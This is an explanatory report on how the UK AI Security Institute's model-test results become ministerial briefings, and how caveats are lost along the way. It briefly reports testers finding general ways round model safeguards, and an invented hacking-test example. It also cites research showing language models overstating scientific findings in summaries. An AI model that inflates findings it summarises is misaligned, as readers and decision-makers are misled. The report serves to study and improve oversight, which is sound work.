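The AI Security Institute's Strategy team had nine people in March 2026, when the institute was advertising for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" to join it. According to the *Strategy Lead* advert, this person would lead all "cross-cutting AI security advice to Ministers", meaning advice that covers several kinds of risk. They would also lead briefing for parliamentary business, where a minister may have to answer questions about a finding in public.

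The team probably works from research teams' findings, requests from ministers' private offices (the officials who manage a minister's papers and diary) and views from other departments. A Strategy Lead has to combine these into one piece of advice. A cyber team may report the share of practice networks that a model broke into, and a biology team how well novices did in a laboratory with the model's help. These results have no common scale, yet a minister may well want to know which problem is worse. The Strategy Lead can give a judgement, but could make it look more like a measurement than it is.

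The essential criteria for the post include "sound judgement on what ministers need to know and how to frame advice". In practice this could mean deciding which caveats a minister sees. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, is a public example of framing. The institute's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, and several hours for a later generation. The department presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement and wrote of "huge strides", though it also reported that every system tested remained vulnerable. An official could have used the same results to warn, just as accurately, that a skilled team could still defeat the safeguards within a working day, and a minister might respond quite differently to that version.

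The AI Security Institute required candidates for Strategy Lead to know how Whitehall works and to show that they could grasp technical material quickly and turn it into "clear, accurate advice". It did not require a technical background, and experience of working with research organisations was only desirable. The top salary was £64,995, just below the lowest package for a research scientist.

A Strategy Associate does more of the analysis and drafting. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Associate* advert, online in August 2026, lists papers for the institute's Executive Committee, and briefings and submissions for ministers. The institute wanted someone who could break a disputed question into parts and identify "what evidence would change the answer". It also asked for experience in strategy consulting or a central strategy team. Knowledge of advanced AI was desirable but not essential.

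Security vetting may limit what each of these people can read. The Associate needed a counter-terrorist check, which does not normally give access to secret material. The adviser in the cyber team had to be willing to apply for developed vetting, a much more thorough check for staff who handle the most sensitive information. The person drafting a paper for a minister might therefore have to rely on a colleague's description of a result. The institute noted that vetting levels were changing, so the Associate role may now require a stricter check.

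### The two-page exercise

Before interviewing candidates for the Strategy Lead post, the AI Security Institute would send them a short scenario and ask for a practice ministerial briefing of at most two pages on a topical AI issue. It encouraged them to use AI. At the interview, they would explain their approach and judgements, then how they had used AI, including their choice of model and prompts.

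The institute was looking for people who could explain technical details to non-experts, put the issue in its political and security context, and structure advice for senior decision-makers. It seems to have cared more about whether candidates could choose what to include and defend the choice than about whether they could write clean prose unaided. This makes sense when a language model can write two fluent pages in seconds. Asking for the prompts also lets interviewers find out whether a candidate gave the model good material and checked its output, which matters because AI-written summaries can introduce errors.

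None of the three abilities explicitly concerns uncertainty. A candidate could presumably do well with a clear, well-organised briefing that made a weak finding sound firm, unless an interviewer asked about it. The exercise also starts from a short scenario, whereas real work may start from a long technical report with the most important caveat in the middle. Finding that caveat is a different skill from writing clearly about an issue somebody has already summarised.

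The exercise does not show how staff write real briefings. The institute may let them use AI for some papers and forbid it for others, especially secret ones.

### Briefings and demonstrations across government

Some staff had the job of getting officials interested in AI before those officials had a decision to make. The AI Security Institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* advert of February 2026 listed duties that included producing briefings, slides and demonstrations with the technical teams, and working with No. 10 on a plan to reach ministers and senior officials in key departments. The officer would also research how very advanced AI might affect each department's work, from health and defence to education. This research could correct a common weakness in technical briefings. A briefing for a health official, for example, may include a model's score on a hacking test but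 not what that score would mean for a hospital.

The same officer would use "sharp, persuasive material that drives action" to prepare the institute's Director, Chief Scientist and Chief Technology Officer for meetings with ministers. So even when a scientist briefs a minister in person, a communications specialist may have chosen the examples and the order of the points.

The AI Security Institute's earlier *Technical Engagement Lead* post, advertised in April 2025, required more expertise. Candidates needed a record of relevant research, and experience of testing models was a plus. The Lead would decide what to tell whom, build interactive demonstrations and adjust the message based on how audiences reacted.

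A demonstration can show a minister what "autonomous" means in a way that a percentage can't, because the minister watches the model find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and recover from its own mistakes. But a demonstration normally shows one success. If a model breaks into a practice network in one attempt out of ten, staff will want to show the attempt that worked, and the audience may leave believing that the model always succeeds. A presenter can prevent this by giving the success rate before starting. Adjusting the message to audience reactions is also risky, since officials may react most strongly to the most alarming version.

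### Senior staff and direct routes to the prime minister

Findings do not have to pass through all these people. While Jade Leung was both UK AISI's Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, she could, in principle, learn of a test result from the staff who produced it and tell the prime minister the same day. No public record shows how often she did so. A direct conversation is fast and lets the prime minister ask questions, but other departments get no chance to object beforehand. Unless somebody takes notes, nobody can later check which caveats came up.

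Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She remains a personal link between the institute and the prime minister's staff, but no longer runs the institute's technical work. The Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" but did not mention a new Chief Technology Officer.

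In June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed Adam Beaumont, a former Chief AI Officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its Interim Director. By the end of November it had two Directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The table gives the latest holder of each post, according to public documents.

| Post | Latest known holder | Date of the evidence |
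|---|---|---|
| Directors | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | November 2026 |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Summer 2026 |
| Vice-Chair | Jade Leung | September 2026 |
| Chief Scientist | Geoffrey Irving | June 2026 |
| Research Director | Chris Summerfield | June 2026 |
| Chief Technology Officer | Jade Leung, until the end of September | September 2026 |
| Chief Strategy Officer | Nate Burnikell, before he became a Director | August 2026 |
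| Prime Minister's Adviser on AI | Jade Leung, until the end of September | September 2026 |

Burnikell has worked in both evaluation and policy. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he led the institute's research and evaluation teams before becoming Chief Strategy Officer. Before that, he worked on the government's Covid-19 taskforce and in the group that set up the Homes for Ukraine scheme. With that background, he should be able to tell when a policy paper claims more than a test can support, though in his new post he is also responsible for the institute's political standing.

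The UK government announced two new AI groups at the centre of government in 2026. The first, announced in July, was the AI Taskforce, which is part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Its job is to drive AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth and public services, so a warning from the testers may reach people whose main task is to promote AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the second, a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

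*Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, published by Raconteur after the July reshuffle, reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. In the same article, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Losing even two people would hurt a Strategy team of nine, particularly if they knew which researcher to ask about which test.

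The directors' letter is a rare case in which outsiders can see what the institute told a prime minister. The four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) is dated 29 November, the day before Burnham faced the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. Burnham read out the letter's conclusion at the hearing. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

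The caveat survived because the directors had put it in the middle of the sentence Burnham was most likely to quote. The press release from 10 Downing Street left that sentence out and quoted Burnham as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The letter may not be typical of the institute's advice, since Burnham asked the day after the letter's date for it to be published, and the directors may have expected this when they wrote it. The passages Reuters quoted are also about the general direction of AI, not the result of a particular test.

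### The American institutes

Much less is public about who does this work in the United States. The joint reports of 2024 show that US AISI could produce technical reports and web summaries, but they do not show who prepared advice for the Commerce Secretary or the president. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement on CAISI named the agencies the centre would work with but did not identify a team to write for them.

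Judging by the organisation chart, a formal paper from the centre to the White House would probably go through officials at NIST and the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report informally, which suggests a shorter route. If the officials report by phone or in meetings, there may be little in writing to compare with the test results.

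The centre's size probably matters too. Its annual budget is roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, so it may not have separate staff for research, delivery, strategy and demonstrations. The people who run an American test may then also have to explain it, which would leave fewer steps at which a caveat could be lost but also less time for testing.

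### Should researchers or policy specialists brief ministers?

A researcher who briefs a minister directly can answer follow-up questions. Suppose the minister reads that a model broke into a practice network and asks whether it could do the same to a hospital. The researcher knows whether the network had working defences and whether staff gave the model hints, while a policy specialist may have to guess or promise an answer later. Direct briefing also removes a stage of rewriting and lets the researcher object at once if the minister draws the wrong conclusion.

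Ministers also like to invoke the authority of scientists. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), Kyle said the institute's staff were "not politicians – nor should they be" and called them scientists focused on rigorous research. On that view, ministers should hear the evidence from the people who gathered it and make the political judgements themselves.

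But besides the evidence, ministers usually need to know what they can legally do, what it would cost and which other department will object, and a specialist in testing models' hacking abilities may know none of this. Researchers can also be too close to their own work. Some will list every qualification without giving the minister a conclusion, and others will overrate a result that took them months to produce. Preparing slides before a release also leaves testers less time to find out what the model can do.

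Policy specialists can supply the missing context, and having some distance from the research helps them ask whether a finding matters at all. The AI Security Institute described its Strategy team as a source of "friendly scrutiny" that keeps the institute honest about its impact.

The same team also has the job of "securing the political support AISI needs to operate", so its members have reasons to overstate or understate a finding. A frightening result makes the institute look necessary and may help it win money or access to models. A result that embarrasses a minister who wants AI investment could lose it goodwill. In the speech in which he praised the institute's scientists, Kyle also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and officials who heard that might well have hesitated to send him a gloomy paper.

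Burnham's government has created the opposite incentive. In the press release about the directors' letter, 10 Downing Street also mentioned another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The Budget came before the letter, so the letter did not win that money, and there is no public evidence that the Strategy team has ever altered a finding to please anyone. Many government bodies both give advice and defend their budgets, but the conflict deserves more attention at UK AISI because much of the evidence behind its advice is secret, which makes the advice unusually hard for outsiders to check.

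The institute's public reports avoid part of the problem. DSIT stated that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The Strategy team can't do the same, because its work includes making recommendations to ministers. It can still present each finding separately from the recommendation, so that a minister can accept one and reject the other.

Policy specialists should probably write most of the papers, provided that a researcher approves every sentence about the test and joins the meeting when the finding is new or serious. The researcher also needs to be able to complain to someone outside the Strategy team if the wording overstates the results, and the Chief Scientist would be an obvious choice. In its adverts, the institute expects researchers and policy staff to work together on briefings, but it mentions no rule that a researcher must approve the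 final text.

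## How a test result becomes a ministerial briefing or submission

Staff who have a test result need to get a paper about it through their department to a minister. UK AISI has not published a template for such papers. Other departments' guidance and the accounts of people who have worked in government show the usual route, though the Cabinet Office, which took over UK AISI in July 2026, may do some steps differently.

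### From commission to decision

The most detailed public instructions for writing submissions come from the Department for Work and Pensions, which released them in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). The instructions are old, and the department deals with benefits rather than AI, but the basic structure seems to have lasted. The Institute for Government tells ministers to expect an explanation of why they need to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation, usually with the evidence in an annex.

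A submission starts when a minister asks for one or when officials decide that a problem needs a minister's decision. Most test results probably reach ministers the second way. According to *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's official guidance on analytical quality, whoever commissions a piece of analysis should tell the analysts what they need to know and, if possible, how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. That conversation may never take place, because UK AISI normally has to choose its tests before any minister has asked a question. The minister may then want to know whether to warn hospitals, when the testers had set out to learn whether the new model was better than the last one.

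An official then writes a draft. DWP told its officials to speak to the minister's private secretary before sending a submission, and to include a "Do Nothing" option if appropriate. Ministers typically had five working days to reply to a routine paper. Officials who needed an answer the next day had to explain why.

The next step is a technical check. The Government Analysis Function requires someone other than the analyst to check the analysis, even when the work is quick or simple. It also recommends checking that the document presenting the results reflects them accurately. DWP had a similar rule that a second person must check all the data in meeting briefings. But a person who only checks data can miss a bad inference. For example, they might confirm that a model took over a practice network in three attempts out of ten, but not object when the next sentence claims that British businesses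 are in danger.

The draft then goes for clearance, in which senior officials and other teams agree to the text. Greenway (2017), in *Submissions of authority*, described from his own time as a civil servant a "sign-off gauntlet" that could include the press office, finance staff, scientists, economists and special advisers, who are a minister's political appointees. He had seen submissions circulate for months without the minister knowing that anyone was working on them. Officials may have only days to clear a paper about an unreleased model, so they would have to shorten this process or skip parts of it. That would leave fewer people who could delete a caveat after the technical check, but also fewer who could notice that one is missing.

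Greenway also pointed out that clearance serves the department's most senior official, who wants the department to present a united front. If two security experts disagree about how serious a finding is, the easiest way to get both to sign off is to use vague wording that both can accept, which would hide their disagreement from the minister.

The private office puts the cleared submission in the minister's "box", a package of papers to read and decide on. The office can also pass instructions back to officials. The Institute for Government (2024) advises ministers to tell their private offices what kinds of evidence they want to see for and against each option. A minister could require every paper on an AI test to include the main reason the finding might be wrong.

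Finally, the minister agrees, refuses or asks for more work, and the submission becomes part of the formal record. The minister may have less choice than the submission suggests. In the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warns against papers that offer three options when two make no sense and the third is the one officials want. Greenway complained that when a paper arrives late, the minister must either accept a delay or be "bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation".

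### The parts of a submission and where a caveat can go

The table lists the main parts of DWP's template, which included evidence and risks as items within the discussion. The last column is an inference about where a caveat on a test result would fit.

| Part | What DWP wanted | Where a caveat could go |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | What the minister has to decide, in at most 100 words, including any cost | In the sentence that reports the finding |
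| Recommendation | What the minister should do | As a condition, such as "agree, unless the public version passes the same test" |
| Timing | A deadline and the reason for it | As the date when better evidence will be ready |
| Discussion | Background and arguments, in at most two pages | Next to the argument it weakens |
| Evidence | A recommendation that rests on the evidence "or at least refers to it" | In a sentence on what the test left out |
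| Risks | The risks of each option, such as damage to reputation | Only if it makes an option riskier |
| Annexes | Further detail | Anywhere, at any length |

DWP wanted the issue, recommendation and timing to fit on one page, and the discussion to take less than five minutes to read. A minister can therefore decide after reading only the first page. DWP warned its staff that if something was not in the main submission, "it probably will not be read". Greenway wrote that no minister would ever read every word of every annex. Researchers who agree to move a caveat to an annex should assume that the minister won't see it.

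The template has no heading for weaknesses in the evidence. The "Risks" heading covers what might go wrong if the minister chooses an option, so an author could complete it properly without mentioning that the test was short or the network undefended. Such a caveat gets onto the first page only if somebody argues for it, and the 100 words or so available there must also cover the cost and the deadline.

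### From a score to a policy option

An author has to add a lot to a test result before it can support a decision, as an invented example shows. A developer plans to release Model X to the public in nine days. UK AISI has had the model for six days and has tested whether it can take over a practice network built to resemble a small company's. Model X succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the best model already on sale failed in all ten of its attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the developer had switched off Model X's safeguards for the test.

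| Step | Example | What the author has to add | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Model X took over the practice network in 3 of 10 attempts | That the test worked properly | The researchers who ran it |
| Capability claim | Model X can take over a small, undefended company network without human help | That the practice network is like real ones, and that no shortcut helped the model | Researchers, with people who test real networks for a living |
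| Risk claim | Releasing Model X will lead to more attacks on small companies | Who would misuse it, what they can already do, whether the safeguards would stop them and how well companies defend themselves | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the police, intelligence agencies and UK AISI's safeguards team |
| Policy option | The government should warn small companies before the release | What a warning would cost, whether anyone would act on it and what else the government could do | Policy officials, economists and lawyers, with the minister deciding how much risk to accept |

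Each step needs facts that the previous one does not contain, and nobody in the last column can supply all of them. The largest gap is between capability and risk. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that criminals use Model X to make *a* attempts on company networks, and that the safeguards fail to stop a share *g* of them. A share *v* of the targets are as weak as the practice network, and attempts on those succeed with probability *p*. If attempts on better-defended targets always fail, the expected number of break-ins is *a* × *g* × *v* × *p*. If *a* is 1,000, *g* is 10%, *v* is 20% and *p* is 30%, the expected number is six.

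UK AISI's test estimates only *p*. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% range for *p* of roughly 7% to 65%, so the expected number of break-ins could be between about one and 13. But if nobody has tested the public version's safeguards, *g* might be between 1% and 50%, which would put the number between less than one and 30. The minister would therefore learn more from a test of the safeguards than from another ten runs of the network test. Some of these criminals would also have broken in without Model X, so the release would cause only part of the total harm.

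Authors can make mistakes even at the first step, when they turn a score into a capability claim. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared how well people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a minister's briefing would be wrong to say that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed, though this is an easy mistake to make. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate. Writing a feasible protocol also does not show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

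### One finding, two briefings

In this example, the minister has a call with the chief executive of Model X's developer the next day and has to decide what to ask for. An official has half a page to brief the minister. Both briefings below are invented, like the test, and the first leaves out the caveats.

> You are speaking to the developer's chief executive tomorrow, nine days before the company releases Model X. In UK AISI's tests, Model X hacked into a company network and took control of it with no human help. The best model now on sale failed at the same task every time. This is a major advance in AI hacking, and criminals could use Model X against British businesses from the day it is released. You may wish to ask the chief executive to delay the release until we are confident the model is safe.

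Most of this is close to the truth. The official has shortened "practice company network" to "company network", so the minister may now believe that Model X attacked a real firm. "Took control" is accurate for three attempts but suggests that the model always succeeds. The official treated the absence of defenders and the disabled safeguards as technical details and left them out, although both affect whether criminals could use the model in this way. "Major advance" is based on one comparison. The last sentence sets a condition that UK AISI could never meet, because it does not declare models safe.

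The second briefing keeps the caveats that would change what the minister asks for.

> You are speaking to the developer's chief executive tomorrow, nine days before the company releases Model X. In UK AISI's tests, Model X took over a practice company network without human help in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result mainly concerns small organisations with weak security. It does not show whether Model X could take over a well-defended network. The developer had switched off the safeguards for our test. We do not know whether those in the public version would stop a criminal, and this matters more than anything else we could find out before the release. UK AISI needs four days to test them. The best model on sale failed all 10 attempts, though that is too few to be sure it can't do this. Model X may be more capable than our short test showed. You may wish to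 ask for access to the public version tomorrow, and to decide about a delay when we have the results.

The official chose the caveats by asking whether the minister would act differently without each one. Because the safeguards were disabled, the request is for access for four more days of testing rather than a delay. The lack of defenders in the test affects whom the government should warn. The comparison with the older model matters because delaying Model X would achieve little if criminals could already buy something equally good. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures are decent evidence, but not proof, that a model succeeds less often than that. The short length of the test matters because the minister could otherwise assume that Model X can do no better than three successes in ten.

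The official left out the 95% range of 7% to 65%. The range is wide, but the minister would make the same request at either end. Even at 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of getting in. The official also left out how much UK AISI spent on each attempt and how it built the network. These details belong in an annex, in case the chief executive disputes the result.

The second version is about twice as long and less exciting, and a minister who reads only the first paragraph will miss the point about safeguards. If the official had room for only three sentences, that point should probably replace the one about missing defenders in the first paragraph, because what the minister should say on the call depends on the safeguards.

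### The rules on evidence and advice

Civil servants must follow the Civil Service Code, which has had a basis in statute since 2010. Its objectivity standard requires them to base advice on the evidence, present the facts and options accurately, and not ignore inconvenient facts. They also must not knowingly mislead ministers. An official who hid the fact that safeguards were disabled, to make Model X look more dangerous, would be breaking the Code. But caveats are probably lost more often because an official cuts them to save space without realising that they matter, which might not break the Code.

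The government's 2010 guidelines on scientific and engineering advice are more specific about uncertainty. Under them, departments should tell decision-makers in plain language how uncertain the evidence is, how much the analysis depends on the uncertain parts, and what new information might change the advice. The second briefing on Model X roughly does this.

*The AQuA Book*, which the Government Analysis Function revised in 2025, divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. The book uses "shall" for strict requirements and "should" for recommendations that people must either follow or explain why they have not. Analysts "shall" describe any limits on how others can use their work, while commissioners "should" understand and apply those limits. The researcher who hands over a test result therefore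 has a stricter duty than the official who later decides what fits on the first page of the briefing.

These standards probably cover UK AISI's tests. The UK government's functional standard for analysis applies to all analysis done by or for government, whether or not an analyst does it, and the Government Analysis Function counts scientific and technical research as analysis. UK AISI does not appear to have explained publicly how it applies these standards. The passages on AI in *The AQuA Book* offer little help because they discuss how officials use AI to do analysis, rather than how to test AI.

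Some of the Government Analysis Function's general advice fits pre-deployment tests well. The Function recommends more checking when a method is new, as many AI tests are. If there isn't time for enough checks, it asks staff to say so in an assurance statement that lists the known limits. It also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. For a test of an early version of a model, such as the o1 model that UK AISI tested in 2024, this could be the day the developer releases the final version. Ministers would then know to ask whether the result still holds.

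### Where informing ends and advising begins

On 18 December 2025, DSIT said in its press release for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the report was not meant to recommend policy, and that it was neither a prediction about the future nor an assessment of real-world risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), released the same day, says the report "will be used to inform policy decisions". These statements are compatible, because officials can use a finding even if the testers have not recommended what to do about it.

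Besides giving test scores, the AI Security Institute wrote in the report that, without robust safeguards, models' scientific abilities are available to everyone, "including those with harmful intentions", and that some barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". These statements go partway from test results to claims about risk, which tests of scientific ability cannot establish on their own.

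The institute also asked readers not to treat the report as a forecast, which is hard when a headline finding is that the length of hacking tasks models can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. By mid-2025, models could complete tasks of just over an hour. An official planning for 2027 will probably calculate that three more doublings would make that more than eight hours by mid-2027. In the body of the report, the institute called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time may be shorter. The institute left this caveat out of the executive summary and DSIT left it out of the press release, which made the finding sound less worrying.

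A sentence is advice if it depends on a judgement about what the government should do. "You may wish to ask for a delay" is therefore advice, even in a paper that officials call a briefing. But an author can also steer a minister without recommending anything, by choosing which facts to include. The choice of facts in the first briefing on Model X would push the minister towards a delay even without its last sentence.

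The Foreign Office deals with a similar problem in its diplomatic telegrams. It encourages diplomats to comment on what events mean for British interests, but prefers them to keep the comment separate from the factual reporting. Separating the two in UK AISI's briefings would make it easier for a researcher to check the facts without having to agree with the advice, though an author could still choose facts selectively.

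Staff at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do give advice within government. The institute wanted its Strategy Associate to "land a recommendation, and follow through to a decision". There are reasons to keep such recommendations modest. Developers might become less willing to give UK AISI access if any test could end in a request to delay a release, and the institute lacks much of the knowledge needed to weigh the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks. But a minister who gets a finding without a recommendation will ask somebody for one, and that person may know less about the test. UK AISI is well placed to recommend more testing, as in the second briefing, because that recommendation depends mostly on what testers know. It should probably recommend warnings or delays only in papers that other departments have helped to write.

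### What the public can see of the advice

No submission or private briefing about a particular UK AISI test appears to be public. Parliament has received more general accounts, which don't show what the institute advised about any one model. In February 2024 the Science Secretary wrote to a Commons committee about the institute's approach to evaluations (*Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's understanding of unreleased models complements the work of regulators (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said the institute's role was to build an evidence base "to inform government decision making".

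Ministers have been inconsistent about which tests they will discuss. In January 2026, when asked whether the institute had tested the latest models from four companies before release, Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities and refused to give a "running commentary" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five months later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that the government and the NCSC had then advised companies and regulators on what to do (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

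Outsiders can also request information under the Freedom of Information Act, and DSIT has answered such requests about the institute. For example, in *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), DSIT released some of the information requested about invitations and costs for an AI Safety Institute event in San Francisco. But a request for a submission on a test would face several exemptions.

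One of them, section 35, covers the development of government policy and communications between ministers. The UK government explained in a response to another request that officials must weigh this exemption against the public interest in disclosure, and that the information usually becomes less sensitive with time. Section 36 protects the effective conduct of public affairs, and section 43 protects commercial interests, which could include a developer's interest in an unreleased product. The ICO (2025), the regulator that handles freedom of information complaints, let DSIT use both to withhold records of ministerial meetings about an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services.

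Two exemptions cover national security. Section 24 lets departments withhold information to protect national security, but they have to consider the public interest. The ICO (2025) investigated DSIT's refusal to release a report connected with the 2024 general election. DSIT gave the requester a redacted copy during the investigation, and the ICO let the redactions stand. Section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to the security bodies. This exemption is absolute, as the Upper Tribunal set out in *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024), so officials don't have to consider the public interest. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of those bodies, so at least some of a submission about a serious hacking result would probably be withheld.

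The other exemptions protect less than they appear to. In November 2025 the First-tier Tribunal (2025) ordered the housing ministry to disclose information it had withheld under section 35. In *Cabinet Office v ICO* (2025), the Upper Tribunal found that the Cabinet Office had applied section 36 correctly but ordered disclosure because the public interest favoured it. Once ministers have decided on a policy, departments also cannot use the parts of section 35 that cover policy and ministerial communications to withhold statistics that informed it. Test scores might count as such statistics. Requesters would probably have the best chance if they asked for the figures behind a decision that ministers have already announced, about a model since replaced by newer ones.

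## What happens to uncertainty when findings are shortened

Submissions and private briefings on AI tests stay secret, so outsiders cannot count how often caveats disappear before the advice reaches a minister. Researchers have measured the same kind of loss where both the long and the short document are public, mainly in health research and climate science. The dossier that Britain published before the Iraq war is a well-documented case from government.

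Uncertainty can be lost when a writer drops a caveat or strengthens a claim, or when the writer keeps the caveat but the reader misunderstands it. Comparing the short text with the long one will catch a missing caveat, but it won't show whether readers understand the caveats that remain.

### Press releases about health research

*Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories that followed. It looked for advice more direct than the article's, causal claims stronger than the article's when the research had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. The article was the baseline, so exaggeration already in it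 did not count.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The odds ratios are 6.5, 20 and 56. Even for conclusions about humans, which had the highest ratio, exaggeration was only about nine times as common in the news when the press release contained it as when it did not.

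Much of the overstatement in science news was already in the universities' press releases, although journalists usually get the blame. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) points out that scientists approve these releases. A researcher's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, including for briefings on AI tests. A scientist who knows what a sentence is supposed to mean may not notice when its wording means something else.

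The 2014 study was observational, so it cannot prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. People may be inclined to overstate some findings whether or not the press release does. Exaggerated releases also got slightly more coverage in all three categories (59% against 52% for advice), but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices sent them draft releases, and they randomly allocated 312 of these to four groups. In the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, for instance by writing "may" when a study had found only a correlation. In the second, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions,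 and the control group got an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could refuse any of the suggestions.

When releases were compared by their randomly assigned group, the results barely differed. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to adjust the release's claims and 52% when they had not. Explanations of cause and effect appeared in 15% of news stories compared with 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the press offices had started writing more cautiously on their own and had rejected many of the researchers' suggestions, so releases in different groups were often similar.

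The researchers therefore also sorted the releases by their actual wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news stories when it was in the release, and in almost none otherwise. This comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, because careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. However, journalists do copy from press releases, so the wording of the releases probably caused at least part of the difference.

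Even when a press release contained a separate caveat, four in five news stories left it out. When the release worded its main claim carefully, two in three stories did too, though some would have done so anyway. Caution did not seem to put journalists off. In the randomised comparison, 53% of releases in the groups with a suggested caveat got coverage, compared with 56% of the others.

An institute's web summary of an AI test is fairly similar to a press release, and Raconteur and the Center for AI Policy used the 2024 summaries in ways that fit these results. A ministerial briefing is less similar. Its author does not need news coverage, but has less space and may want a decision.

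### Summaries written by AI

UK AISI has encouraged job candidates to use AI in writing a practice briefing, so errors in AI summaries matter here too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, though not every model summarised every text.

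A conclusion counted as broader than the original if it dropped the quantity or the specific group, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. Each change can look harmless. With the invented Model X from the previous section, "Model X took over a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts" becomes "Model X takes over company networks", and then "the government should warn companies about Model X".

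Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. When researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Across the models tested with it, the instruction raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

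Three of the models also summarised medical articles that experts had already summarised for a digest read by doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Although Peters and Chin-Yee were studying overstatement, their abstract overstated this result by shortening it to "nearly five times more likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

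Peters and Chin-Yee's method also has limits. A present-tense sentence can be justified, and the human summaries came from specialists, who may be more careful than an official in a hurry. They recommended Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet increased the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, and the increase only just missed statistical significance, so the lack of a significant difference is a weak reason to trust it.

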